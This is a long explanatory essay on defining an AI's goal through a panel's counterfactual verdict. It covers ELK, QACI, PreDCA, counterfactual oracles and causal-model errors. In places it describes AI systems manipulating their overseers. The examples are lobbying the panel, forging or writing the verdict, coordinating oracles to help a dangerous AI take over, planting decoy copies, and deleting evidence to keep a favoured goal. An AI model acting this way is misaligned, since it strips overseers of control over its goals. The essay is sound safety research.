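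The problem affects a verdict-reading AI in two places. First, "the panel has decided" is a latent variable in the designers' model of the laboratory, and they need to find its counterpart in the AI's model. Second, the verdict has to be interpreted. If it reads "permissive, provided the AI treats customers fairly", fairness is a variable in the panel members' heads, and it too needs a counterpart in the AI's model. Limiting the panel to two fixed verdicts avoids interpreting free text, but u_cautious and u_permissive still have to refer to the right things.

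The designers must find a matching structure in the AI's model and also make the goal refer to it. Even if the AI has an excellent concept of fairness, for example, they may have no way of making the goal refer to that concept.

### The verdict and the file

A record is easier to find than a decision. The designers could define V_off as the contents of a certain file at noon on Friday. Those contents are an exact string of symbols, and the definition doesn't mention people or decisions. But anything that can write to the file can set the AI's goal.

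This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose the file is a form with one option already ticked, and in 10% of switched-off worlds the panel is too busy with the failed launch to fill in the form. In the fault example, a panel that does decide is cautious with probability 0.306. The last column gives the value of the same action as before (1 if the verdict is permissive, −2 if it is cautious).

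| What the designers read | Chance of "cautious" | Value of the action |
|---|---|---|
| The panel's decision, if it always decides | 0.306 | 0.08 |
| The form, with "permissive" already ticked | 0.275 | 0.17 |
| The form, with "cautious" already ticked | 0.375 | −0.13 |

If the form has "cautious" ticked in advance, the AI doesn't act, even though no panel member has changed their opinion. The designers can fix this by leaving the form blank and treating a blank form as no verdict. They could also require the form to agree with signed ballots and a recording of the meeting, which would rule out most accidents, though a capable forger could still fake all three.

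Alternatively, they could build a world model with a separate slot for the panel's decision. But training the model to predict accurately doesn't guarantee that the slot will contain the panel's actual decision. The model might predict the panel members' behaviour by some other route, then fill the slot with whatever decision would explain that behaviour. Its predictions would be just as good, but the slot would hold the wrong decision whenever the members act against their own judgement, for instance because someone is threatening them.

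### A reporter that learns what people would believe

Another approach is to train a second network, a *reporter*, to read the world model's internal state and answer questions such as "What did the panel decide?" In 2021, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, explained how this could fail and named the problem *eliciting latent knowledge*. Its example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI's model might represent the theft even though the predicted video looks normal.

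People train the reporter on cases where they are sure whether the diamond is there. A reporter that translates the model's knowledge into plain language answers all of these correctly. So does a reporter that works out what a person watching the video would believe. The two give different answers only when the video would fool people, and in those cases people can't supply the right answer for training.

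A reporter can also learn to predict what its designers would believe about a verdict instead of the verdict itself. Suppose the designers train a reporter on a thousand real meetings whose outcomes they know. One possible reporter gives the panel's actual decision, and another gives the decision the designers would infer from the records. Both get all thousand right. In a switched-off world where somebody has forged the minutes, the second reporter gives the forged decision. Adding cases of forgery to the training data helps only with forgeries the designers detected, because a reporter that predicts the designers' beliefs will get those right too.

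Training may even favour this second reporter, because a good world model already has to predict how people form beliefs and the reporter can reuse that computation. Translating the model's variables into "the panel decided" could be much more complicated if those variables don't match human concepts.

*The Pointers Problem Distilled* describes the corresponding failure for an AI trained on people's rankings of possible worlds. Such an AI optimises people's estimates of how good a world is, so it treats suffering that people can't see as acceptable. People can't see a switched-off world at all, so every answer about it relies on the reporter continuing to work in cases that nobody has checked.

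ARC currently looks for what it calls "mechanistic" estimates of how a system behaves. It has no precise definition of the term, but its informal rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. For example, a low error on 100 random inputs doesn't justify assuming that the average error is low. By that standard, a thousand correct answers about real meetings wouldn't justify trusting the reporter about an imaginary one. The designers would need an argument based on how the reporter computes its answers.

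### Christiano's idealised deliberation

Some proposals try to define the people and their verdict mathematically, to avoid depending on a trained reporter. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) presented what he believed was the first precise specification of a goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences, though he didn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

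*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) summarises the construction in two steps.

1. Make a mathematical model of one person's brain.
2. Specify an environment in which that brain spends centuries reflecting on what is good. The AI's utility function, U, is whatever the brain comes up with.

The environment also gives the person access to powerful resources. The result is a definition that we can state without evaluating, like "the number of primes below 2^(2^100)". The AI doesn't have to run the whole deliberation either. It can reason about the likely outcome and improve its estimate by studying or questioning real people.

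This removes the search for a panel inside a learned model, because the designers supply the brain. It also removes the laboratory, the failed launch and everyone else's reactions, but the designers then have to decide what to put in their place. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* gives hunger as an example. Hungry people reason badly and are less charitable, which is a reason to leave hunger out, but the capacity to suffer from it may be part of what makes people care about others. The post argues that every such simplification is a decision about ethics, as is the choice of how long the deliberation lasts. The choice of whose brain to use would also be controversial.

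These choices would stop mattering if careful thinkers would all reach the same conclusion given enough time. According to the post, this is possible but too uncertain to bet the future on. If the deliberation ends with a slightly wrong function, an AI that optimises it hard may produce a very different outcome than it would have with the right one. A switched-off panel has the advantage here because it consists of real people in a setting the designers didn't invent.

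Another objection is that the AI might still influence the deliberation. To judge the AI's actions, the people inside the construction have to work out what it does, perhaps by simulating it. An AI that knows this could behave in a way that persuades them to choose an easy goal. Defenders replied that the deliberation should start with no input from the AI and shouldn't run any powerful AI. The people could let in a model of the AI later, once they understood how to do so safely. The switched-off world needs the same precaution, because engineers investigating why a machine failed to start may well run its software on another computer.

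### Leake's replaced question

Tamsin Leake's *question-answer counterfactual interval*, or QACI, starts from a piece of data, which Leake calls a "blob". Leake and Persson's *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal* gives the mathematics, and Leake's *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan* explains the reasons for it. The construction works roughly as follows.

1. In the real world, a person receives a block of data, the question, and some time later saves another block, the answer.
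2. The AI considers many hypotheses about how the world works. In each one, it looks for the places where these two blocks occur.
3. It replaces the question with a different one and computes what would then have stood where the answer stood.
4. It uses the new answer to form the next question and repeats the process. A chain of short intervals can therefore stand in for a long deliberation, which ends by producing the AI's goal.

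The AI has to find only two exact strings, the question and the answer. The thinking happens in whatever lies between them, so nobody has to define "person" or "decide". If a question contains a thousand random bits, a given string of the same length has about a 1 in 10^301 chance of matching it by accident, so almost any match the AI finds will be the original or a copy.

Copies of the question are the main difficulty. Some lead only to harmless nonsense. For example, replacing a backup of the question on a disk that nobody reads has no effect on the answer. A causality test removes these copies by requiring that a change to the question can change the answer. But the AI or some distant civilisation could build copies to pass this test. Either could fill a warehouse with machines that each hold the question and respond to any replacement with an answer the builder chose. If the AI made 999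 fakes, and the construction gave every match equal weight, the real person would determine only 0.1% of the result.

The construction therefore has to give the correct locations more weight than all the fakes together, even if the AI fills almost everything it can reach with fakes. The program could exclude the AI's own fakes by considering only places that existed before the AI's first action, if it can find that moment in each hypothesis. This wouldn't exclude fakes made earlier or by somebody else.

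Replacing a question also disturbs people much less than switching off an AI does. The person expects a question and gets one, so nothing seems broken, and the interval can end before the change has many other effects. Designers could use the same method with the panel by giving it a real question a week before the launch and later computing the panel's answers to replacements. However, the AI mustn't write the replacements, because it could choose wording that leads the panel to an answer that suits the AI, and the counterfactual would no longer be free of its influence.

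### Kosoy's search for those who could have prevented the AI

Vanessa Kosoy's proposal, PreDCA, finds the people who came before the AI and tries to infer their values directly instead of using a verdict. It is named for its three stages, "precursor detection, classification and assistance". It relies on two tools from infra-Bayesian physicalism, her mathematical theory of agents. The first determines which programs are running in the universe, given a hypothesis about it, and the second determines whether a given program is an agent and what utility function it has.

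1. *Detection.* An agent H is a *precursor* of the AI if H could have followed some policy under which the AI's program would never have run.
2. *Classification.* The AI works out which precursors are human. If a hypothesis contains precursors that are neither humans, animals nor earlier AIs, the AI discards that hypothesis.
3. *Assistance.* The AI combines the utility functions of the human precursors and pursues the result.

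PreDCA uses a world without the AI to find the relevant people, while a verdict-reading AI uses one to find out what they decide. In the fault example, the operators are precursors because they could have declined to press the button. The panel members might not be precursors if they could not have stopped the launch. Many irrelevant people also qualify, including nearly everyone whose actions could have prevented the programmers from being born. Kosoy notes that the definition might include every human who ever lived and some earlier hominids.

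To find the actual user, she suggests measuring how closely each precursor interacts with the AI. The program calculates how much an agent's later observations would reveal about the AI's action if that action were random. The user should score very high because they see every symbol on the screen. A similar calculation measures the agent's effect on the AI, and the user is the precursor with the quickest loop of influence to and from the AI.

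The AI can't improve its score by changing people, because the definition picks out people as they were before the AI changed them. It also can't do so by creating people with convenient values, because anyone whose existence depends on the AI's actions can't be a precursor. There is no channel for stating preferences, so the AI can't tamper with one.

One technical objection resembles the problem of conditioning on an event with probability zero. If a hypothesis makes it certain that H creates the AI, supposing that H does otherwise contradicts the hypothesis, and the calculation has no meaningful result. In reply, Kosoy proposes also considering slightly vaguer versions of the hypothesis that leave H's choice open.

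Another objection concerns hypotheses in which the AI is inside a simulation. The simulator could have decided not to run the AI and is therefore a precursor, so a hostile simulator might supply the AI's goal. The classification stage is meant to remove these hypotheses, but Kosoy had no concrete plan for building a good enough classifier. A critic suggested that a simulator could also make itself, rather than the human, appear to be the user. Kosoy answered that the simulation has to reproduce everything the AI can see, including the user's responses, so the simulator can't weaken the link between the AI and the user. She also conjectured that an AI and its user would come to similar beliefs about the world because they share it and observe each other closely. If so, the user would also have to believe any hypothesis that misled the AI.

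Kosoy also acknowledges that PreDCA, like verdict reading, has the problem of fully updated deference.

A deeper disagreement is whether people have finished values to find. Kosoy thinks these values are already implicit in the algorithm a person's brain runs, even if the person can't state them. Some researchers argue instead that people have no settled preferences about, say, the distant future, and form them only by reflecting. Where a verdict depends on such reflection, PreDCA would have to extract it from people who haven't yet reflected.

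Of the three constructions, QACI is the most useful for a panel's verdict, because a designer can at least specify exactly what the AI should look for. However, the AI can't tell from a block of data alone who wrote it. Kosoy's condition that the relevant people must predate the AI would help exclude fakes that the AI makes, but the switched-off world may also contain fakes of the panel from other sources.

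### After the failed start

Suppose the operators press the button on Monday morning and nothing happens. If the counterfactual uses do(S = off), the engineers who take the machine apart will find that every component works. The world model has no examples of such an investigation, so its predictions about what happens next may be peculiar. The engineers might suspect sabotage, and security staff might spend the week interviewing the panel. If the counterfactual uses a chance breaker instead, the engineers find that it has fired, and everyone goes back to work.

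By Tuesday, the laboratory wants a working system. Holding the switch off keeps the staff from restarting the same machine, but they could install an earlier version, rent a competitor's AI or build a new one. If the panel normally uses an AI to draft its papers, it will now use another one. V_off would then be partly produced by that AI, even though nobody had tried to influence it.

Discussions of oracles had already raised this difficulty. The counterfactual oracle that Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed predicts what will happen if its answer is erased before anyone reads it. Suppose such an oracle predicts some quantity two days ahead, and a dangerous AI takes over after one day. That AI then controls the quantity and can make the prediction come true. It could adopt a policy of doing this for any oracle whose answer, in the worlds where people read it, persuades them to build such an AI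 sooner. An oracle that predicts this policy has a reason to give the persuasive answer.

This can also work in a chain. If a second oracle made its prediction a day earlier, the AI that the first oracle helped to create might appear within the second oracle's two days. The second oracle then has a reason to bring the date forward again. The bargain requires a dangerous AI that will accept a loss in its own world for a gain in a different one, where the answer wasn't erased. It also requires that somebody would have built a dangerous AI anyway, since the chain only makes it arrive earlier. Several oracles that could cooperate without communicating might not need the second condition.

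If a dangerous AI in the switched-off world knows how the real AI gets its goal, it can use the more direct method of writing the verdict itself, and so control an AI in a world it will never reach. It would do this only if it cared about the real AI's world. But a rival AI that just wants the panel's help with its own plans could corrupt V_off just as badly.

The danger is greatest if the laboratory's AI is supposed to protect people from dangerous systems. Removing it makes a takeover more likely, and the verdict comes from the world without it. Critics of oracles made the same point about a society that relies on them for safety, because every prediction then comes from a world where the oracles have gone silent.

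One remedy for oracles was to suppose that a single erasure hides every oracle's answer. The equivalent here is to switch off other AIs along with this one, but listing them is difficult. Another remedy for oracles was to limit predictions to a few minutes, so that no new AI would have time to take over.

Designers could also install an alarm in the real panel's room to detect signs of interference by an AI. The switched-off world would contain the same alarm, and if it goes off there, the program ignores the verdict and uses u_cautious. But someone has to find the alarm in the learned model, and a capable rival might avoid triggering it. False alarms are also a problem. If they occur in 5% of switched-off worlds, the chance of using u_cautious rises from 0.306 to about 0.34. The example action then has a value of −0.02 instead of 0.08, so the AI does nothing.

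### When to read the verdict

A panel that votes a minute after the failed launch hasn't met any rival AI, and it may not even know that the launch failed. It also hasn't had time to think. Later verdicts can draw on more discussion, but they come from a less familiar world.

Suppose the chance that the panel still hasn't thought the matter through falls by 30% each week, and the chance that no other AI has shaped its opinion falls by 2% each week. If the two are independent, the chance that the panel's verdict is both considered and free of another AI's influence changes as follows.

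| Weeks after the launch | Panel has thought it through | No other AI has shaped its opinion | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 26 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 52 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

With these invented rates, the best time is about eight weeks. Different rates would change the date, but waiting eventually stops being worthwhile if the benefit of further thought levels off while the risk of interference keeps growing. The date also has to be fixed in advance, because a rule such as "when the panel feels ready" would let a rival AI delay the verdict until it had won the panel over.

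The panel could instead reach its verdict before the launch and seal it in an envelope. The AI could then read a real verdict without needing a switched-off world. A later verdict is worth the trouble only if it contains something the panel couldn't have provided beforehand. It can reflect news that arrives after the launch, such as a new law or an accident at another laboratory, but not anything the panel would have learned by watching the AI work. If the launch can wait a few weeks, the envelope looks like the better choice for most of the panel's decisions. The counterfactual could be kept for the few questions that depend on later events.

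A long deliberation also raises an ethical problem, because to predict eight weeks of argument accurately, the AI may need such detailed models of the panel members that the models themselves have experiences. If it estimated V_off by simulating a thousand possible versions of a five-member panel for eight weeks each, it would simulate 40,000 weeks, or about 770 years, of human life, and it might repeat the calculation whenever it got new evidence. Some of the simulated people would be frightened or under suspicion of sabotage. The AI may be able to predict the verdict from a much coarser model, as people do when they guess how a colleague will vote. But the designers would have to ask for a coarser model explicitly, since an AI that gains from a more accurate estimate of V_off has a reason to add detail, and nobody knows how detailed a model of a person must be to matter morally.

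## How errors in the model change the goal

Observations usually expose ordinary mistakes in an AI's world model. If the model predicts that the panel answers email within an hour and the replies take a day, the next round of training corrects the model. No observation can correct a wrong prediction about the switched-off world, because that world never occurs. The error stays in the model, and since V_off selects the utility function, the AI pursues a different goal from the one its designers intended. It may pursue that goal very competently, because all its predictions about the real world can still be right.

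Looking at V_off won't necessarily reveal the error either. The designers compute V_off because they don't know what the panel would decide, so a surprising answer could be a mistake or a discovery. An error in V_off also does more damage than an error in a forecast, because it affects every choice the AI makes and not only the plans that rely on the forecast.

### An arrow that points the wrong way

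In the fault example, an arrow runs from F to S because operators who see a fault leave the AI off. Suppose the AI learned its model from a daily log of whether the machine was faulty, whether it was off, and what the panel thought. Faults and switch-offs are correlated in the log, but they would also be correlated if the arrow ran from S to F, for example because a machine that is left off gets cold, collects damp and develops faults. With suitable probabilities, both models reproduce the log exactly.

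| | Faults cause switch-offs | Switch-offs cause faults |
|---|---|---|
| Off and faulty | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.108 × 0.833 = 0.09 |
| Off and sound | 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 | 0.108 × 0.167 = 0.018 |
| On and faulty | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.892 × 0.011 = 0.01 |
| On and sound | 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.882 | 0.892 × 0.989 = 0.882 |
| Chance of a fault under do(S = off) | 0.1 | 0.833 |
| Chance of a cautious verdict under do(S = off) | 0.35 | 0.72 |

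The panel reacts to faults the same way in both models, so its verdicts don't help distinguish them. The models' predictions differ only when the AI intervenes on the switch. If faults cause switch-offs, do(S = off) removes the arrow into S, and faults stay rare. If the arrow is reversed, so that switch-offs cause faults, no arrow points into S. The intervention then has the same result as conditioning on S = off, and the likelier verdict changes from permissive to cautious.

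The gap is wider for the three-step counterfactual, which gives 0.31 in one model and 0.72 in the other. The example action, worth 1 under the permissive utility function and −2 under the cautious one, therefore has a value of 0.08 in the first model and −1.15 in the second. An AI that wrongly believes in the damp will refuse to do something the panel would probably have allowed, while an AI whose model leaves out real damp will do something the panel would probably have forbidden.

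*Which counterfactuals should an AI follow?* illustrates this problem with a jury example. If RM joined the brawl because he belonged to the gang, supposing he missed it doesn't change his membership. But the brawl may have been the gang's initiation ceremony, in which case missing it means he never joined the gang. Armstrong adds that most laws of physics work equally well in both directions of time, so people can often draw a causal arrow either way.

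Timestamps settle many of these cases. If the log shows a fault at nine o'clock and a switch-off at ten, the switch-off didn't cause the fault. But a daily log records both under the same date, and a fault that develops slowly may have no clear starting time.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

This ambiguity is typical. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) sorts questions about a causal system into three layers.

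- *Association*: how often are panels cautious when the AI is off?
- *Intervention*: how often would they be cautious if someone switched the AI off?
- *Counterfactual*: given what this panel actually did with the AI on, what would it have decided with the AI off?

The *causal hierarchy theorem* states that, for almost every structural causal model, complete knowledge of one layer leaves some questions in the layers above it unanswered. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

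One example concerns a medical treatment. Half of all patients receive it, half recover, and recovery is statistically independent of treatment. The obvious explanation is that the treatment does nothing, but the data also fit a model in which a quarter of patients would recover only with the treatment and none of them receive it. In that model, treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from 1/2 to 3/4.

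A randomised trial would reveal this, but it could not establish what a particular panel would have done with the AI off. Suppose experiments show that panels are cautious with probability 0.306 whether the AI is on or off, and that the actual panel, with the AI on, is permissive. If the AI's presence makes no difference to any panel, this one would also have been permissive with the AI off. But the experiments would give the same results if every panel that would be cautious with the AI off turned permissive with it on, and an equal number changed the other way. In that case, the chance that this panel would have been cautious with the AI off is 0.306/0.694 = 0.44, and the value of the example action falls from 1 to −0.32. No experiment can distinguish these possibilities, because nobody can observe the same panel both with and without the AI.

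In exceptional cases, such as when one variable simply copies another, experiments settle the counterfactual too. These cases are rare under other definitions of rarity as well. Ibeling and Icard (2021) prove in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* that substantive causal inference without assumptions is possible only in a "meager" set of models, the topological term for a negligibly small set.

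Bareinboim and colleagues warn that their theorem does not prove causal inference impossible. Much of the field consists of finding assumptions that let researchers draw causal conclusions from data. If designers know that faults cause switch-offs, and that nothing else influences both the operators and the panel, they can calculate the correct 0.35 from the log. That knowledge can't come from the log, though, and an AI that learns everything from data may end up with an assumption that nobody chose.

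### Other errors that fit the record

A model can have every arrow pointing the right way and still leave out a common cause. Suppose the operators and the panel know about all the faults, but the log records only some. The unrecorded faults are concentrated in the periods when the AI was off, so the model wrongly attributes much of the panel's worry to the switch itself.

| Share of faults in the log | Chance of a cautious verdict that the model gives for do(S = off) |
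|---|---|
| None | 0.72 |
| 50% | 0.66 |
| 90% | 0.50 |
| 99% | 0.37 |
| All | 0.35 |

When the log records only half the faults, the model does hardly better than when it records none. A cautious verdict is as likely as a permissive one even if the log misses only one fault in ten, because sound machines are rarely switched off and a few unrecorded faults therefore account for a large share of the switch-offs among machines that appear sound.

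Models also merge things that usually behave alike. Suppose a model has a single variable for what the laboratory's staff think, and 90% of the messages it learned from come from operators. In the switched-off world, an operator would favour caution with probability 0.1 and the panel with probability 0.306. The merged variable gives a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.306 = 0.12, so the example action appears to be worth 0.64 instead of 0.08. The model still predicts the day's messages well because operators write most of them.

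Some errors come from extrapolation. Suppose the model predicts how often a panel is cautious from the hours it spends with the AI each week. Panels are cautious 5% of the time at 40 hours, 15% at 20 hours and 20% at 10 hours. A straight line through these figures reaches 25% at zero hours. But people who don't use the AI at all may distrust it far more than light users do, and a curve that rises steeply below 10 hours and reaches 50% at zero fits the data equally well. The action is worth 0.25 if the model uses the straight line and −0.5 if it uses the curve.

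When the AI reads a verdict, the most harmful error is probably to ignore the agent's action, as Holtman's predictor does, because the AI then keeps running in the "switched-off" world. In the earlier lobbying example, the AI's persuasion lowers the chance of a cautious verdict from 0.306 to 0.05. If the predictor includes that lobbying, the AI takes 0.05 as its estimate of V_off, and the manipulated verdict becomes the goal.

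Designers can catch the crude version of this error with a quick check: run the predictor with several different actions and see whether the predicted future changes. But a predictor might respond to single actions and still make wrong predictions about a long silence. Random exploration, one of the remedies mentioned earlier, produces almost no long silences if the agent explores one step at a time. If the agent does nothing in a random 1% of steps, a run of 100 silent steps has a probability of 10^−200. To produce long silences, the agent would have to randomise whole days or weeks, and the exploration would then amount to a chance breaker. Random actions can also do harm, and Holtman lists damage to a safety interlock as one possibility.

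### When the goal changes midway

An AI that goes on learning may correct some of these errors, but each correction changes its goal. Suppose it gives probability r to the reversed arrow. The chance of a cautious V_off is then

(1 − r) × 0.306 + r × 0.717

which passes one third when r is about 0.07. An AI that is 95% sure of the correct arrow takes the example action, and one that is only 90% sure doesn't. If it reads a maintenance report about damp that raises r from 5% to 10%, it stops halfway through the job.

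Stopping may be the right response to the report, but leaving a job half done can be worse than finishing it or never starting. An AI might have removed a building's old heating system before it began to doubt that it should install the new one. If it averages over both models from the beginning, it can allow for such changes and put off steps that it can't undo. But training often produces a single network with no record of the alternatives. The estimate could then jump from 0.31 to 0.72 overnight without the AI having planned for it.

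Whether the AI could gain by steering its own learning depends on how its program uses later estimates. If the program treats V_off as a fixed but unknown fact and averages over its uncertainty correctly, the AI gains nothing by biasing the evidence.

The program might instead score each day's results with that day's estimate of V_off. The AI's actions then influence the data it sees, the data influence the estimate, and the estimate determines the reward. Suppose the AI can read one archive about relaxed panels and another about worried ones. If it reads mostly about relaxed panels and then trains on what it has read, its model may come to predict a permissive verdict. An ideal reasoner would correct for how it chose its evidence, but ordinary training doesn't do this automatically. So although the AI can't influence the people in the switched-off world, it can influence its model's predictions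 about them, which has the same effect on its reward.

A third kind of program scores all future results with today's estimate, which may give the AI a reason to prevent learning. Suppose it has settled on "permissive" and can repeat the example action once a day for ten days, for a total score of 10. If it predicts that tomorrow's training will change the estimate and make it stop, it expects to lose 9, so it would gain by deleting the maintenance report. Designers could suppress this incentive as Holtman does for his input terminal, but the AI would then fail to prepare for the change.

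### Do good predictors learn the true structure?

These errors would matter less if capable systems reliably learned the right causal model. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that performs well after a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximately correct causal model of everything that affects its utility.

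The proof recovers the model from the agent's decisions. Suppose one change to the environment happens with probability p and another with probability 1 − p. As p varies, the agent's best decision switches at a value that depends on the environment. Enough of these values determine the model's arrows and probabilities. Richens and Everitt measure an agent's *regret*, which is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible. As long as regret is small, errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to it, and weak causal links may be missing. They tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables.

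The theorem applies to any agent, however it was trained, but only if the agent can cope with interventions on every relevant variable, including those it can't see. It also covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, although Richens and Everitt expect they could extend it. For the switch, the condition would require the agent to perform well when someone sets S to off, but an agent that is off makes no decisions. A second system could make predictions about the machine while it is off, but testing them would require switching the machine off at random. Richens and Everitt also note that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data don't determine, however strong its incentive.

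A later theorem asks less of the agent. In Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, the agent stays in one environment but has to achieve many different goals there, each of which may consist of several sub-goals in sequence. If it can, its behaviour contains enough information to reconstruct P, the probability that a given action leads from one state to another. The error is at most

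√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here n is the greatest number of sub-goals in a sequence, and δ is the agent's failure rate compared with the best possible agent. One extracts the probabilities by offering the agent a choice between two incompatible sub-goals and seeing which it pursues. Richens and colleagues tried this in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error shrank roughly as 1/√n, even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

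However, this theorem gives only a weak guarantee for rare events. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error for an event with probability 0.5 is at most about 0.07. For an event with probability 0.001, the limit is about 0.005, nearly five times the probability itself. An agent could therefore be good at goals with a hundred steps and still treat a one-in-a-thousand switch-off as impossible. Richens and colleagues also point out that when two variables change in the same time step, almost any set of these probabilities is compatible with an arrow in either direction. The daily log has this ambiguity, and an agent can achieve every goal in its own environment without resolving it. The theorem also assumes that the agent can observe the whole state of its environment, but a panel's opinions are never fully observable.

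Experiments show that a trained network can predict very well and still have an incorrect model of the structure behind its data. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, whose street network has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Almost every next turn the networks proposed was legal, and a probe could identify the taxi's current intersection from their activations more than 90% of the time. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips.

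The researchers then tested whether the networks allowed the same continuations after two different routes to the same intersection, given the same destination, as they should. A correct map scores 1 on this test. The network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10, and the one trained on slightly varied shortest routes scored 0.05. Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a street map from the directions produced by a network trained on random walks. The map contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. Random errors don't explain these faults, because adding errors to correct directions at the network's error rate gave a map much closer to the real one.

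The faulty maps made detours harder to handle. The network trained on shortest routes reached its destination by a valid route about two thirds of the time when detours replaced only 1% of turns, and less than one time in ten when they replaced 10%. A switch-off is a kind of detour, since it takes people away from the course of events the model trained on.

The network trained on random walks did much better, scoring 0.50 on the equivalence test and producing valid routes 97% of the time even when random detours replaced half of its turns. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello, where a network trained on synthetic games learned the board much better than one trained on championship games. This suggests that random variation in the data helps a model learn about cases that purposeful behaviour rarely reaches, which is some evidence for switching AIs off at random.

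Ordinary tests can miss these errors. In a version of Connect 4 with 1,000 rows, players may drop a disc into any of seven columns until it is full. A program that picks columns at random, without seeing the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Two different positions can allow the same moves for hundreds of turns before their legal moves differ. Similarly, a model that merges the panel with the operators may make no visible mistake until something happens that affects them differently.

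*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tests what a model has learned by examining how it extrapolates from a small amount of new information. A transformer trained on planetary orbits predicted the planets' paths very accurately, but its extrapolations didn't favour Newtonian mechanics, and its predictions implied a nonsensical force law. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) investigates why, and notes that the failure persists in a network the size of GPT-2 trained on 20 billion tokens. It contrasts Kepler, who described the shapes of orbits, with Newton, who explained what produces them. A model like Kepler's can predict where a planet will be next month but not what would happen if someone removed the sun, and a question about V_off is like the question about removing the sun.

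These experiments tested small networks and, on a set of logic puzzles, language models that are now at least two years old. GPT-4 solved every puzzle but scored only 0.21 on the equivalence test. Newer models may represent the world more coherently, but better predictions alone wouldn't show this, since the older models already predicted well.

### Remedies and their costs

Random switch-offs deal with the reversed arrow most directly. Suppose designers install breakers that switch the AI off at random across many launches. If at least eleven of the first twenty panels that decide with the AI off are cautious, the designers conclude that switch-offs cause faults. When the true rate of cautious panels is either 0.35 or 0.72, this rule is wrong at most about one time in twenty. If the breaker fires in one launch out of a hundred, collecting twenty cases takes about 2,000 launches.

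Finer distinctions require far more data. The action in the example depends on whether the chance of a cautious verdict is below one third, and the correct value is 0.306. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 1,000 switch-offs, or 100,000 launches. If the breaker fired in one launch out of ten, 10,000 launches would be enough, but people would lose a tenth of them. Even then, the experiment measures how panels behave in general. Because of the causal hierarchy theorem, it can't show what this particular panel would have decided with the AI off, given what it has said with the AI on. Designers who want a goal they can check might do better to define it by what panels decide under the intervention instead of by the full counterfactual.

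An easier safeguard is to train several models and let the AI take an action only if it is permitted under every model. If each of five models has a 20% chance of getting the arrow backwards, and their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is only 0.03%. But models trained on the same log will tend to have the same errors, and then five are little better than one. The rule also blocks many permitted actions, because one wrong model is usually enough to block an action, and with independent errors there is a 67% chance that at least one of the five is wrong.

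Designers could learn more from extra models by deliberately looking for disagreement. They would train one model to fit the log, then train a second to fit it equally well while making its V_off as different as possible from the first model's. If the second training succeeds, the log doesn't determine the goal, and the designers know which question to investigate. If it fails, the result is reassuring only to the extent that the search was thorough.

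Computing V_off from a frozen copy of the model keeps the goal from changing midway, so the AI can't alter it by choosing what to read. But freezing the model also preserves its mistakes. An AI whose model had a reversed arrow would keep that error even after an engineer had explained the damp. Replacing the frozen model on fixed dates, after people have examined the new version, seems a reasonable compromise, because the goal would then change only when people expected it to.

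People need to be able to read the model for that examination. Richens and colleagues suggest that their method could help, since it needs only the agent's choices, not its activations. In its basic form, the method reconstructs the real environment, whereas designers looking for errors want to know what the agent believes. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure recovers the agent's own model if the agent acts nearly optimally according to that model. The procedure would still not show which way an arrow points within a single time step.

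People can often add that arrow themselves. An engineer who has worked with the operators knows that they leave faulty machines off, and can write this into the model by hand, as Holtman's programmers do with the large-scale graph. Of all the remedies, this probably gives the most improvement for the effort, because it takes one conversation and, with a complete fault log, moves the answer from 0.72 to 0.35. But it works only for mechanisms that people understand. The engineer may never have thought about damp, and nobody can write down everything that shapes a panel's opinion.

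Holtman is sceptical that any technique can reduce the risk from learning errors to zero, and recommends several independent layers of protection. One layer could be caution about V_off itself. Averaging over models already provides some caution, since a 7% chance of a reversed arrow is enough to rule out the example action. Designers could be stricter and require an action to be worthwhile under every model that has a probability of at least 1%. But in a complicated world, almost any action would fail this test under some model, and doing nothing isn't always safe. An AI that runs a hospital's power supply, for example, can't just stop when it is unsure what a panel would have wanted.

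Alternatively, the AI could pass close decisions to the real panel, such as those where it puts the probability of a cautious verdict between 0.2 and 0.5, and do as the panel decides. This would catch many errors in V_off, including some nobody had anticipated. But the AI can influence the real panel, so for these decisions it again has a reason to lobby. A wider range lets the panel correct more errors, but it also gives the AI more decisions where it can gain by persuading the panel.
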